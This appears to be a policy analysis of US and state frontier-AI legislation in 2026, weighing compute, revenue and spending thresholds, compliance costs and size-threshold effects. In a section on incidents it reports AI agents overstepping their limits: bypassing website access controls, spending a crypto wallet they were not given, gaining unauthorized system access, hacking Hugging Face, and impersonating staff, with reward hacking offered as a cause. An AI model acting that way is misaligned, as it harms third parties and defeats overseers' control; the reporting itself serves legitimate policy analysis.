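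Some bills have no size test. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require every developer above a compute threshold to join a Department of Energy testing program, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were also working in September 2026 on a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models.

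### Stronger bills at the end of 2026

By December 4, three more demanding proposals were before Congress, but none had become law. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

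| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lead sponsors** | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| **Stage** | Revised bill | New bill | Discussion draft |
| **Who evaluates models** | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| **Main control** | Evaluations, with no binding federal safety standards | Approval needed before an advanced model's release | Government safety standards for models, with power to block release |

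Obernolte had not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act, though Trahan said the two were still talking. That left the SAFE AI Act as the only bipartisan proposal of the three, with Maloy as its one Republican backer. The bill would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, and let the government limit how fast a company's AI capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months.

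Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes the SAFE AI Act as covering "frontier models" and gives no compute or revenue figure. The choice of trigger matters more for bills like these than for SB 53. A retailer wrongly placed in California's upper tier has to write documents. Under a licensing law, it might have to wait for permission to release a harmless product, and under the SAFE AI Act, officials with scarce skills would work in its offices. If such a law missed a dangerous startup, the startup would also escape much more than a duty to publish. Heavier duties therefore make both errors more harmful, which strengthens the case for a trigger based on the model's abilities, applied after a simple first screening.

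A narrow federal trigger has less of a downside if state laws stay in place. If a federal law covered only the biggest developers, California or New York could still regulate the rest. Jacobs called the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" for this reason.

### Anthropic's draft and the 10^25 threshold

In October 2026, a leaked draft bill started a dispute over how low a compute threshold should be. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) reports that Anthropic had been showing the confidential draft to lawmakers and Politico obtained a copy. A company spokesperson confirmed the draft and called its contents "sensible policies".

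The draft classified models trained with more than 10^25 operations, one-tenth of the state laws' threshold, as frontier models. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objected that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage startups. But he said in the same post, reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), that some of the ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies.

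The arithmetic gives his objection some support. At the price used in earlier examples, a run of 10^25 operations costs $10 million, which many venture-backed companies could raise. If computing became ten times cheaper, the same run would cost $1 million.

A size condition would answer the objection. If the heavier duties also required, say, $1 billion in AI spending over three years, the startups Sacks had in mind would remain exempt however cheap compute became. Anthropic had supported a condition of this kind in California the year before. But it would also exempt a small company whose model could help build a biological weapon. A middle course would be to apply the duties in stages. Crossing the compute threshold would trigger a report and a basic evaluation, and the remaining duties would apply if the company was larger or the evaluation result was worrying.

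Safety advocates attacked the draft from the other side. Their complaint was about what it would let the government do to the companies it covered:

- The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control.
- To do so, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no deference to the department or to outside evaluators.
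- Evaluators could certify themselves, without meeting a government standard.
- State frontier laws would give way to the federal one.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, thought the draft had good provisions on company security and on AI that automates AI research, but was much weaker overall than the July FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

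The two complaints are independent. A higher threshold or a revenue test might have satisfied Sacks, but not the critics who thought the bill too weak against the largest developers. Stronger powers would not have answered Sacks's objection either. Legislators who narrow a bill's coverage to gain support can win over only the opponents who care about coverage.

### Whether a compromise serves either aim

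Critics can argue that a combined test does poorly at both sparing small firms and targeting dangerous models. Under SB 53, the startup still has to work out whether it is covered, publish reports and prepare for incidents, yet the public learns nothing about whether the startup's model is dangerous. The carmaker has every duty in the law, even though its model barely crosses the compute threshold. A test based only on danger would at least have directed effort at the riskiest models, and a complete exemption for small firms would have saved them the paperwork.

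This criticism is fair for SB 53's lower tier but weaker for combined tests in general. A law with two aims will usually serve each less well than a law devoted to that aim alone. Legislators, however, have to compare a compromise with the bills that could realistically pass, and in California in 2024 the alternative turned out to be no law. Even through the lower tier, the state learns which small companies are releasing frontier models and receives some incident reports. It would get neither if every duty applied only to companies that met both tests.

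Different duties can have different triggers. The emergency power in the July FRONTIER Act depends on danger and applies to every frontier developer, while the expensive continuing assessments depend on the developer's size. Legislators could extend this principle by requiring safeguards based on a model's danger, and setting the amount of documentation, or who pays for the evaluator, based on the developer's size. A startup would then have to protect a dangerous model as carefully as a large company would, but with less paperwork. This would serve both aims better than a single trigger, but it would need reliable capability tests, which supporters of model-risk tiers are still trying to develop.

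Supporters of a narrow law also argue that legislators can start with a few companies and widen the law later. The strength of this argument depends on the bill. The legislature anticipated such a step in SB 53's findings. The July FRONTIER Act would have let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them, so widening it would have required a new act of Congress. It would also have kept states from acting in the meantime. Hashim feared that Anthropic's draft would have a similar effect by using up a rare moment of political interest and forestalling stronger rules.

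## Whether a developer's revenue tracks the danger of its models

Companies with high revenue may tend to have the most dangerous models, even though revenue does not itself make a model dangerous. Anthropic suggested this correlation when it defended SB 53's revenue test. Whether it holds depends on which companies build frontier models and how much they earn.

### Capability, use and safeguards

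The harm to expect from misuse of a model depends on what the model can do, how widely people use it, and how well its developer guards it. In simplified form:

Expected harm = attempts at misuse × share of attempts that get past the safeguards × added chance of success × harm from each success

Suppose two companies offer equally capable models. At the large company, 1,000 people a year attempt misuse and the safeguards stop 99 percent of them, so 10 get help from the model. At the small company, 50 people try and the safeguards stop half, so 25 get help, which makes the small company's model two and a half times as dangerous.

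Revenue should rise with capability because customers pay more for better models, and sales help pay for the next training run. But a company trains a model before selling it, and investors can pay for the training, so the company may reach the frontier well before its revenue rises to match.

Revenue should also rise with use, though price matters as much as the number of users. Fortune (2026) reports that at one point in mid-July 2026, Chinese companies had made six of the top ten models, including the top five, on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers choose among many companies' models. Yet according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, China's six leading AI firms earn only about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. OpenRouter is just one marketplace, but the comparison shows that a cheap model can be popular without earning much.

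Some revenue comes directly from misuse. According to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic estimated in the prospectus it filed before selling shares to the public that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be violating its usage policies. That share of its $16.3 billion in revenue for the first half of the year would be roughly $0.8 billion to $1.1 billion, more than SB 53's whole revenue threshold. The estimate shows how much misuse a widely used model can attract, but it is weak evidence about catastrophic risk because breaking a usage policy need not involve anything like a weapon.

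Safeguards probably improve with revenue, because money pays for security staff and monitoring, so for this part of the risk, high revenue would be a sign of lower danger. The evidence for this link is thin. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) cites government tests in which models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were far easier to hijack and jailbreak than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. But DeepSeek is only one company, and its safeguards may reflect its priorities more than its budget.

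Other catastrophic risks require no customers. A model can escape its developer's control while employees use it internally, and it has more opportunities to do so the more work the developer gives it. Internal use depends more on research than on sales, so a lab with no customers could use its own models as heavily as a lab with many. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling roughly every month.

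### Today's developers

Some accounts of SB 53 understate how many models exceed its compute threshold. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* puts the number at zero, but also estimates that the law covers five to eight companies. These statements are hard to reconcile, because the law applies only to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a frontier model.

The figure of zero is also wrong. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3 passed 10^26 operations in February 2025, and that at least two later models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and xAI's Grok 4, also exceeded the threshold. Singer and Phillips-Robins wrote in October 2025 that outside analysts also placed recent OpenAI models above it. The number is probably much higher by now, since Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would exceed the threshold by the start of 2027.

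The table combines revenue figures with the largest training run for which Epoch AI has published an estimate. Most of the training estimates date from mid-2025 or earlier, so newer models may have used far more compute.

| Developer | Revenue | Largest run with a published estimate (operations) | Tier under SB 53 in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Nearly $4.6 billion in 2025 | Claude Opus 4: 1.5 × 10^26 (speculative) | Large |
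| OpenAI | Over $5 billion in 2025 (estimate) | GPT-4.5: 6.4 × 10^25; analysts put recent models above 10^26 | Large |
| xAI | Far above $500 million, counting SpaceX | Grok 4: about 5 × 10^26 | Large |
| Google | Far above $500 million, mostly from advertising | Gemini 1.0 Ultra: 5 × 10^25 | Very probably large |
| Meta | Far above $500 million, mostly from advertising | Llama 4 Behemoth: 5.2 × 10^25 (preliminary) | Very probably large |
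| Z.ai | $27 million in the first half of 2025 | GLM-4-Plus: 3.6 × 10^25 | Basic if a newer model exceeds 10^26; otherwise none |
| MiniMax | $53 million in the first nine months of 2025 | None on Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 | Basic if it has a model above 10^26; otherwise none |
| Safe Superintelligence | No product for sale, by design | None on the same list | Basic if it has a model above 10^26; otherwise none |

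Anthropic's revenue figure comes from a draft of its prospectus, as reported in *We must pay Google the difference* (Dina, 2026). OpenAI's figure is a lower bound. Its annualized revenue (recent revenue extrapolated over a full year) rose from $5 billion at the start of 2025 to $13 billion in August, according to Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub*. The figures for the two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, come from their IPO documents. Their tiers assume that California's law applies to them.

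The training estimates are less certain. Developers rarely publish their training compute, so Epoch AI infers some figures from a model's scores on standard tests. For models whose compute was known, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Google and Meta are "very probably" large because Epoch AI finds that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, compute doubles in roughly five months, and one doubling would put either company's estimate above 10^26.

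The revenue test makes no difference for the five large American developers. Each earns, with its affiliates, many times more than $500 million, so the compute test alone would put all of them in the upper tier. The revenue test matters only for a developer with a frontier model and low revenue. The table contains no confirmed case, though Z.ai and Safe Superintelligence could be examples.

Comparing developers by revenue also makes the smaller ones look further behind than they are. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research computing in 2025, while Z.ai spent $183 million in the first half of the year. If Z.ai kept up that pace, Anthropic spent about 11 times as much on research computing but had over 80 times the revenue. In October 2026, Epoch AI judged Z.ai's GLM-5.3 to be only six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities.

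### Past releases and the revenue threshold

Applying the $500 million condition to past landmark models can show whether revenue would have identified frontier developers. This check uses the developer's revenue in the calendar year before each model's release and leaves out the compute test for now.

| Model and release | Year that counts | Developer's revenue that year (estimate) | Over $500 million? | Training operations (estimate) |
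|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 2022 | Under $200 million | No | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Claude 3 Opus, March 2024 | 2023 | Under $87 million | No | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| Grok-3, February 2025 | 2024 | Far above $500 million, counting SpaceX | Yes | 4.6 × 10^26 |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | 2024 | Over $1 billion | Yes | 6.4 × 10^25 |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | 2024 | About $380 million | No | 1.5 × 10^26 |

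Most of these revenue figures are inferences. Longterm Wiki's *Charted* puts OpenAI's annualized revenue at $200 million in early 2023, so if sales were rising, the company earned less than that in 2022. Similarly, Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* puts Anthropic's annualized revenue at $87 million in January 2024, so if its sales were rising, it earned less than that in 2023. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI's figures imply that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $1.7 billion in early 2024 and $5 billion a year later.

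The results also assume that no large corporate investor, such as Microsoft in OpenAI's case, controlled either company, because a controlling investor's revenue would have counted too.

The Claude Opus 4 result depends on the difference between annualized and actual revenue. By December 2024, Anthropic's annualized revenue had reached $1 billion, twice the $500 million threshold. But SB 53 counts actual revenue over the calendar year, and Anthropic's sales were far lower earlier in the year. Its revenue grew about twelvefold in 2025 to nearly $4.6 billion, which implies about $380 million in 2024. Rounding doesn't change the conclusion, because 2024 revenue would have exceeded the threshold only if growth had been less than about ninefold.

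Three of the five developers would therefore have counted as small on the day of release. This would have made no difference under SB 53 for GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, since both used well under 10^26 operations. If Epoch AI's central estimate for Claude Opus 4 is right, it was a frontier model, and Anthropic would have owed only the basic duties had SB 53 been in force. However, Epoch AI thinks the figure could be as low as 5 × 10^25, in which case Anthropic might have had no duties under the law.

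The $100 million threshold that Anthropic had proposed would have put the company in the upper tier when it released Claude Opus 4, but the enacted threshold of $500 million would not have. The higher threshold had no practical effect on the company, because SB 53 took effect in 2026 and Anthropic's 2025 revenue was far above both figures.

SB 53 uses revenue from the preceding year, which delays when a developer counts as large. Nolan reports that Anthropic earned $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025, so its revenue passed $500 million around the time it released Claude Opus 4, or soon after. Under SB 53, Anthropic would have counted as large only from January 1, 2026, more than seven months after the release.

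Grok-3 passes the revenue test because Elon Musk controlled both xAI and the rocket company SpaceX, which would have made them affiliates under SB 53. SpaceX's revenue from rocket launches and satellite internet service would have made xAI count as large, regardless of what Grok earned. The test gave the right answer, but it relied on revenue unrelated to AI.

OpenAI and Anthropic both reached the frontier on investors' money before they had much revenue, and a new company could do the same. A defender of the revenue test can reply that the industry was young then and that its leaders now earn enough to be covered. Anthropic earned more than 30 times the threshold in the first half of 2026 alone. This reply answers the worry about today's leaders but not the worry about new companies.

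Safe Superintelligence, the lab that Ball used to argue for a spending test, is one developer whose revenue may not track the danger of its models. Another is Thinking Machines Lab, a startup founded by former OpenAI employees. If it trained a frontier model, its tier would depend on its revenue in the previous year, regardless of how much money it had raised from investors.

### Evidence that danger is concentrated in large firms

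Supporters of the revenue test have good evidence that high-revenue developers build the most capable models. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* listed the top three models on its general capability index as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (166), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 (164) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (162). Both companies earn billions of dollars a year.

The companies with the most compute are also rich. Epoch AI identifies OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs of Google and Meta as the frontier of AI compute in late 2025. These companies are also the most likely to have the strongest unreleased models, because they can train a more capable model than anyone else and use it internally before selling it. However, Epoch AI estimates that the five together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest does other work, but other developers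 could rent some of it for training.

The incidents of 2026 also involved large firms. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its AI agents misbehaving by October 16. In one, an unreleased model got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and used the money in it to complete a task. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that one of its models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems during security testing.

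These cases show that large developers' models can do dangerous things, but counting the cases is a poor way to judge whether smaller developers are safer. OpenAI created its disclosure page after its agents hacked Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which requires a company to describe its risks. A small private lab may not have either of these reasons to disclose anything.

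A company also can't disclose incidents it hasn't noticed. OpenAI learned of three June incidents only in August or September, and has since extended its monitoring to all of its reinforcement learning and evaluation runs. Suppose a large lab and a small one each have 40 incidents in a year. If the large lab detects half of them and the small one detects a tenth, and both publish everything they find, the public will see 20 incidents at the large lab and four at the small one.

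Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, suggested that the Hugging Face attack happened because automated graders had rewarded cheating and hacking during earlier training, which taught OpenAI's models to do more of both. Smaller developers can use automated graders too, and may have fewer people checking what the graders reward.

At least one incident in 2026 took place outside the large developers. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes three events in October in which AI agents probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated staff during an alignment evaluation involving an outside company, Trajectory Labs. The agents accessed no private data. The case became public because Epoch AI, the target, reported it. The case shows that an incident can occur wherever someone runs a capable agent, even if a large company developed the underlying model.

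California may soon have slightly better data. SB 53, in AGORA's copy, requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to publish a yearly report on critical safety incidents, starting in January 2027. Every frontier developer must report such incidents, whatever its revenue, which removes part of the bias. But the yearly report will contain only anonymized and combined information, so readers may be unable to compare developers by size. Small developers also face no civil penalty for failing to report. Most of the OpenAI cases that Forlini describes would probably fall outside the law's narrow definition of a critical safety incident.

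The evidence on use is weaker still, because wide use has not yet measurably increased everyday harm. Polls by Epoch AI and Ipsos in June and September 2026 found no detectable increase in the share of American adults experiencing cyber incidents after the launch of Claude Fable 5. These polls could not detect a small change in the chance of a catastrophe, but they do not support the idea that a model's danger grows in step with its sales.

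### Retailers, banks and oil companies

The revenue test can also cover too many companies, because it counts all of a company's sales. Chilson's *More on SB 53* cites an estimate by the NAICS Association, a business data provider, that about 9,100 American companies had sales above $500 million in 2024. These include banks, hospital systems, retailers and manufacturers. If SB 53 used the revenue test alone, it would cover all of them.

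The compute test excludes nearly all of these companies. Even if Brookings is right that as many as eight fall under the law, that is fewer than one in a thousand. The main reason is the cost of training. At the $1 per 10^18 operations used in earlier examples, a training run of 10^26 operations costs $100 million, a fifth of the yearly revenue of a company that earns $500 million. The company would also have to pay for researchers and failed experiments. As Chilson points out, licensing a model from a developer and customizing it is much cheaper.

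Chilson reads SB 53 as placing no duties on a company that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model. A reader of his newsletter questioned that, because the law counts the compute for "the original training run" as well as for later fine-tuning. If the original developer's compute counted, a bank could become a large frontier developer just by fine-tuning such a model. But the law defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used", which favors Chilson's reading. Without that wording, the compute test would no longer exclude most of the 9,100 companies.

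A few companies outside the AI industry train very large models. Epoch AI estimates that Aramco, the Saudi oil company, used 1.1 × 10^25 operations to train its Metabrain model, about one-ninth of SB 53's threshold of 10^26. Metabrain would have been a frontier model under Anthropic's leaked draft, which set the threshold at 10^25. Fortune reports that Meituan, a Chinese company best known for delivering food, trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. Parameter count alone does not determine training compute, so Meituan's model may or may not exceed SB 53's threshold.

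More companies like these could cross the threshold as computing gets cheaper. If the price fell by 90 percent, a run of 10^26 operations would cost $10 million, or 2 percent of $500 million in annual revenue. Many more retailers and manufacturers could then afford such a run, and any that trained a frontier model would immediately enter the upper tier.

If a law counts all of a company's revenue, a supermarket chain with a frontier model would face much stricter obligations than a startup with an equally capable model, because the chain also sells groceries. Those obligations could sometimes be justified, since the chain's model could be as dangerous as any other developer's. Legislators could instead count only revenue from AI, but that would be hard to calculate for a company like Google, which also uses AI to improve products that earn money from advertising.

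### Revenue compared with spending, capital and compute

None of the models in the backward test is known to have caused a catastrophe, so the sample can show only how well each measure picks out developers at or near the frontier. The sample is also small, and many of the figures are estimates.

Revenue is a good test for the leading American companies in 2026 but a poor one for companies that are still growing. It missed the developers of three of the five landmark releases, and identified the developer of Grok-3 only because of SpaceX.

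A threshold based on research spending would have covered Anthropic earlier. Dina reports that the company's computing and infrastructure costs tripled to $7.33 billion in 2025, which implies about $2.4 billion in 2024. If about 60 percent of that went to research, the share Epoch AI estimates for 2025, Anthropic spent nearly $1.5 billion on research computing in 2024. That would have put it over Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion threshold before it released Claude Opus 4. The year before it released Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic spent only $433 million on compute in total, so the threshold would have covered that model only if it counted planned spending. It would also not have covered Z.ai, whose total expenses in the first half of 2025 were $312 million.

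Regulators could identify an ambitious new lab soonest by the capital it has raised, since the money usually arrives before the training run. But Google and Meta can pay for AI research out of their profits, so a test based only on capital from investors could miss two of the five companies with the most compute. Such a test would also treat a lab that spends its money on frontier training the same as one that spends it on serving customers.

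Compute is tied most directly to the model itself, but which models it covers depends on the threshold. A threshold of 10^26 operations covers Grok-3 and probably Claude Opus 4 but, by Epoch AI's estimates, not the other three releases. A threshold of 10^25 covers all five, along with Z.ai's GLM-4-Plus, but Epoch AI had already identified 33 models at or above that level by mid-2025, including Aramco's.

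## What the revenue test spares startups and academics

California added its revenue test to spare small developers, so the test's value depends on how many small developers the compute test would otherwise cover. Most startups never train a frontier model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that New York's law does not cover companies that only use, license, host or build on models made by others. California defines a frontier developer the same way. A startup that sells a legal assistant built on Claude has no duties under either law, whatever it earns. The revenue test can help only a developer that has started a training run of more than 10^26 operations.

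### The price of 10^26 operations

The cost of such a run depends mainly on the speed and rental price of the chips. Epoch AI uses a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second for Nvidia's H800, a version of the widely used H100. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so suppose each one does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 percent of the peak. Suppose also that each chip rents for $2 an hour.

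- 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 seconds of work for one chip
- 2.5 × 10^11 ÷ 3,600 = about 69 million chip-hours
- 69 million × $2 = about $140 million

Epoch AI assumes that developers will get 15 to 35 percent of the peak speed in the main training phase, which raises the total to between 80 million and 187 million chip-hours.

Prices also vary widely. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median of $1.60 an hour in November 2026 for a group of chips that includes the H100, and $5.45 for the newest group. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists H100s at $1.49 to $6.98 an hour. Amazon charges $5.97 for capacity that customers reserve and pay for in advance. The table uses Google's TPUv7 for the speed of a current chip. It does about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much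 computing power is used*.

| Assumptions | Chip-hours | Price per hour | Cost of 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 at 40% of peak speed, round price | 69 million | $2.00 | $140 million |
| Same, at the November 2026 median | 69 million | $1.60 | $111 million |
| Same, at Amazon's reserved price | 69 million | $5.97 | $415 million |
| H100 at 15% of peak speed, median price | 187 million | $1.60 | $300 million |
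| Newest chips, 2.3 times as fast | 30 million | $5.45 | $165 million |

At posted prices, then, newer chips do not make the run cheaper. Renting chips like the H100 has not become cheaper lately either. Sarı's median price for the H100's group rose from $1.35 in October 2024 to $1.60 two years later, although the mix of chips and providers changed. Only the oldest group in the index became cheaper, falling from $1.77 to $1.06. Cheaper computing may eventually bring many poorer developers over the compute threshold, but prices for the two newer groups have not yet fallen.

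Many chips run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, so a developer could save money by training at the lower precision. SB 53 counts operations equally at any precision, so such a developer might cross the compute threshold for about half the price.

A developer with the money may still be unable to get enough chips. Finishing 69 million chip-hours in 90 days takes about 32,000 chips, and SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) describes a market in early 2026 with high prices and almost no chips available.

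### Which startups and universities could cross the threshold

A startup that has raised $20 million could pay for about 1.4 × 10^25 operations if it spent everything on chips at $2 an hour. That is one-seventh of the state laws' 10^26 threshold. It would exceed the 10^25 threshold in Anthropic's leaked draft, so Sacks's complaint about startups is stronger against that draft. To cross 10^26, a startup needs well over $100 million for the final run alone, plus money for salaries, data and failed experiments.

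The revenue test therefore helps a small group of developers with a lot of capital and few sales. Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab would be in this group if they trained frontier models. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* named Safe Superintelligence as a lab that New York's original spending test would probably have covered, because people thought it was doing large training runs without revenue.

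These developers have money, but they are small compared with the leaders. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, a $140 million training run equals about 31 hours of its spending. A lab that puts most of its money into one run has much less left for lawyers and safety staff.

A university would have even more trouble reaching 10^26 operations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) says academic institutions lack the computing power to do research at the scale of large developers. A single university could probably cross the threshold only with a very large gift, a public computing cluster or an industry partner.

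### What compliance costs

Nobody has published a good estimate of what SB 53 costs a developer. The figures in the Senate floor analysis of the bill cover the state's costs. California's Department of Justice expected to spend $1.1 million in the first fiscal year and $2 million a year after that, mainly on eight staff. That estimate seems to predate the amendment that sent incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services instead of the department.

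The closest estimate for developers concerns an early version of New York's RAISE Act, which was stricter than the current law and required regular outside audits. In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) asked several leading chatbots to read the bill and estimate the hours a frontier company would need to comply. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. The highest first-year estimate is about a year's work for one and a half full-time employees.

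At an assumed $200 an hour, the cost would be:

| | Hours | Cost | Share of a $140 million training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1,070 to 2,810 | $214,000 to $562,000 | 0.15% to 0.4% |
| Each later year | 280 to 1,600 | $56,000 to $320,000 | 0.04% to 0.23% |

This is weak evidence because the chatbots' estimates were not based on observing any company, and they differed by a factor of more than two. The estimated hours also leave out auditors' fees and the computing used to evaluate models. Rinehart took the spread as a sign of how unpredictable the bill's costs were.

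Official estimates may also be too low. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, compares the state's estimate with chatbots' estimates for a different California rule, which requires businesses to assess privacy risks. The state expected 120 hours of work in the first year. Claude and Grok estimated 400 to 580 hours, up to almost five times the state's figure, while ChatGPT's range of 90 to 250 hours included it.

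Compliance would be cheap for a company that trains frontier models even if the cost estimates were far too low. If the true cost of the RAISE Act were five times the highest estimate, the first year of compliance would take about 14,000 hours and cost $2.8 million, or 2 percent of the cost of the training run.

### What developers already did voluntarily

The extra cost of a law also depends on what a company would have done without it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) notes in its findings that the major developers had already adopted and published safety frameworks, though not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. Anthropic told the Assembly committee that the bill would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow", and named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as companies with similar approaches. SB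 53's sponsors called its requirements minimal compared with what companies were already doing.

For these companies, the law added legal deadlines, state filings and the risk of penalties to work they had mostly done already. A startup without a safety framework would have to start from nothing, so complying would cost it more. Exempting the startup avoids that expense, but it also leaves out the kind of company whose behavior the law would change most.

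Anthropic also argued that unless SB 53 made voluntary practices binding, developers of increasingly powerful models could have a growing incentive to cut back their safety programs to compete. That incentive may be strong for a startup trying to catch up, and the revenue test does not remove it.

### Fixed costs and costs that grow

Only some compliance costs weigh more heavily on small firms. The table sorts SB 53's duties by what makes them more expensive.

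| Work required | What makes it cost more | Who must do it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and reviewing a safety framework | Little; mostly a fixed cost | Large developers |
| Assessing a model's risks before release | More models, with more capabilities | Large developers |
| Publishing the basic report on a model | More releases, at little cost each | All frontier developers |
| Investigating and reporting critical safety incidents | More use of the models, and weaker safeguards | All frontier developers |
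| Telling safety staff about their rights | More safety staff | All frontier developers |

The usual argument for exempting small firms applies best to the framework, because a company with one model needs nearly as complete a plan as a company with ten. It applies only partly to risk assessments. A company that releases one model a year has fewer to do, but each one takes expertise that a small team may lack.

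The basic duties cost little at any size, because the report fits in an ordinary model card and critical safety incidents should be rare.

Revenue is a fairly good measure of what most small businesses can afford, but not of what an investor-funded AI lab can afford. In the earlier example, a $2 million framework took 40 percent of the revenue of a company that earns $5 million. But if that company has trained a frontier model, it has already spent roughly $100 million or more on computing, and the framework would cost at most about 2 percent of that.

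Penalties are a stronger reason to treat startups differently. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected that SB 53 could impose a $1 million fine for a paperwork error, and asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company above the $500 million threshold, but 20 percent for a company with $5 million in revenue. Legislators could reduce that burden by capping penalties at a share of revenue while keeping the duties in place.

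New York imposes an extra cost on large developers only. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, they pay the costs of administering the act in "pro rata shares". The act does not say whether the shares depend on revenue, number of models or something else. If the work cost $2 million a year, the same as California's estimate for its Department of Justice, and five developers split it equally, each would pay $400,000, whether it was Google or a startup that had just passed $500 million in revenue. If the shares followed revenue, the startup would pay almost nothing.

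SB 53's whistleblower rules, one of its more disputed burdens, apply to developers of every size. In *More on SB 53*, Chilson argues that they could work as a "layoff shield". A safety employee who expected to lose their job could report a danger, ask a court for a temporary order and delay the dismissal for months on little evidence. That delay would hurt a startup with 30 employees more than a company with thousands. The law lets a developer dismiss someone for conduct unrelated to the claim, but if the employee disputes the reason, the startup would have to pay lawyers to argue it.

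### What happened at France's 50-employee threshold

Economists worry that firms will stay small to avoid rules that begin at a certain size. The best-known evidence comes from France, where many labor laws start to apply at 50 employees. A firm of that size must, for example, set up a works council and share profits with its workers.

Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen studied these rules in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), using data on the population of French firms from 1995 to 2007. They started from a standard economic model in which better managers run larger firms. Without the rules, the number of firms should fall smoothly as size increases. The rules lead some managers who would have employed slightly more than 50 people to stop at 49, which leaves a cluster just below the threshold and a gap just above it.

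The researchers used these distortions to work out how expensive the rules must be for firms to avoid them in such numbers. The rules cost a firm about as much as a 2.3 percent increase in its labor costs. The researchers' main estimate, which assumed that French wages could only partly adjust downward, was a loss of 3.4 percent of GDP. If wages could fall freely, the loss would be 1.3 percent. A threshold can therefore do considerable damage even if the rules above it look modest, partly because it keeps productive firms from growing.

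### Why $500 million in revenue may work differently

The French result does not carry over directly to frontier AI. A French manufacturer can avoid the rules by not hiring its fiftieth worker, and it loses only what that worker would have added. An AI developer has to turn away customers to keep its revenue below $500 million.

Suppose the duties for large developers cost $3 million a year and each extra dollar of sales brings 50 cents of profit. A developer at the $500 million revenue threshold would need another $6 million in sales to cover the cost. It would gain from staying below the threshold only if it otherwise expected revenue between $500 million and $506 million. Frontier developers tend to grow too fast for such a narrow range to matter. Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold in 2025, and investors in a company like that want more growth.

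The French rules also cover a great many firms, while only a few AI developers are near the threshold. Even if one of them held back its sales, economists could not detect the effect the way the French study did.

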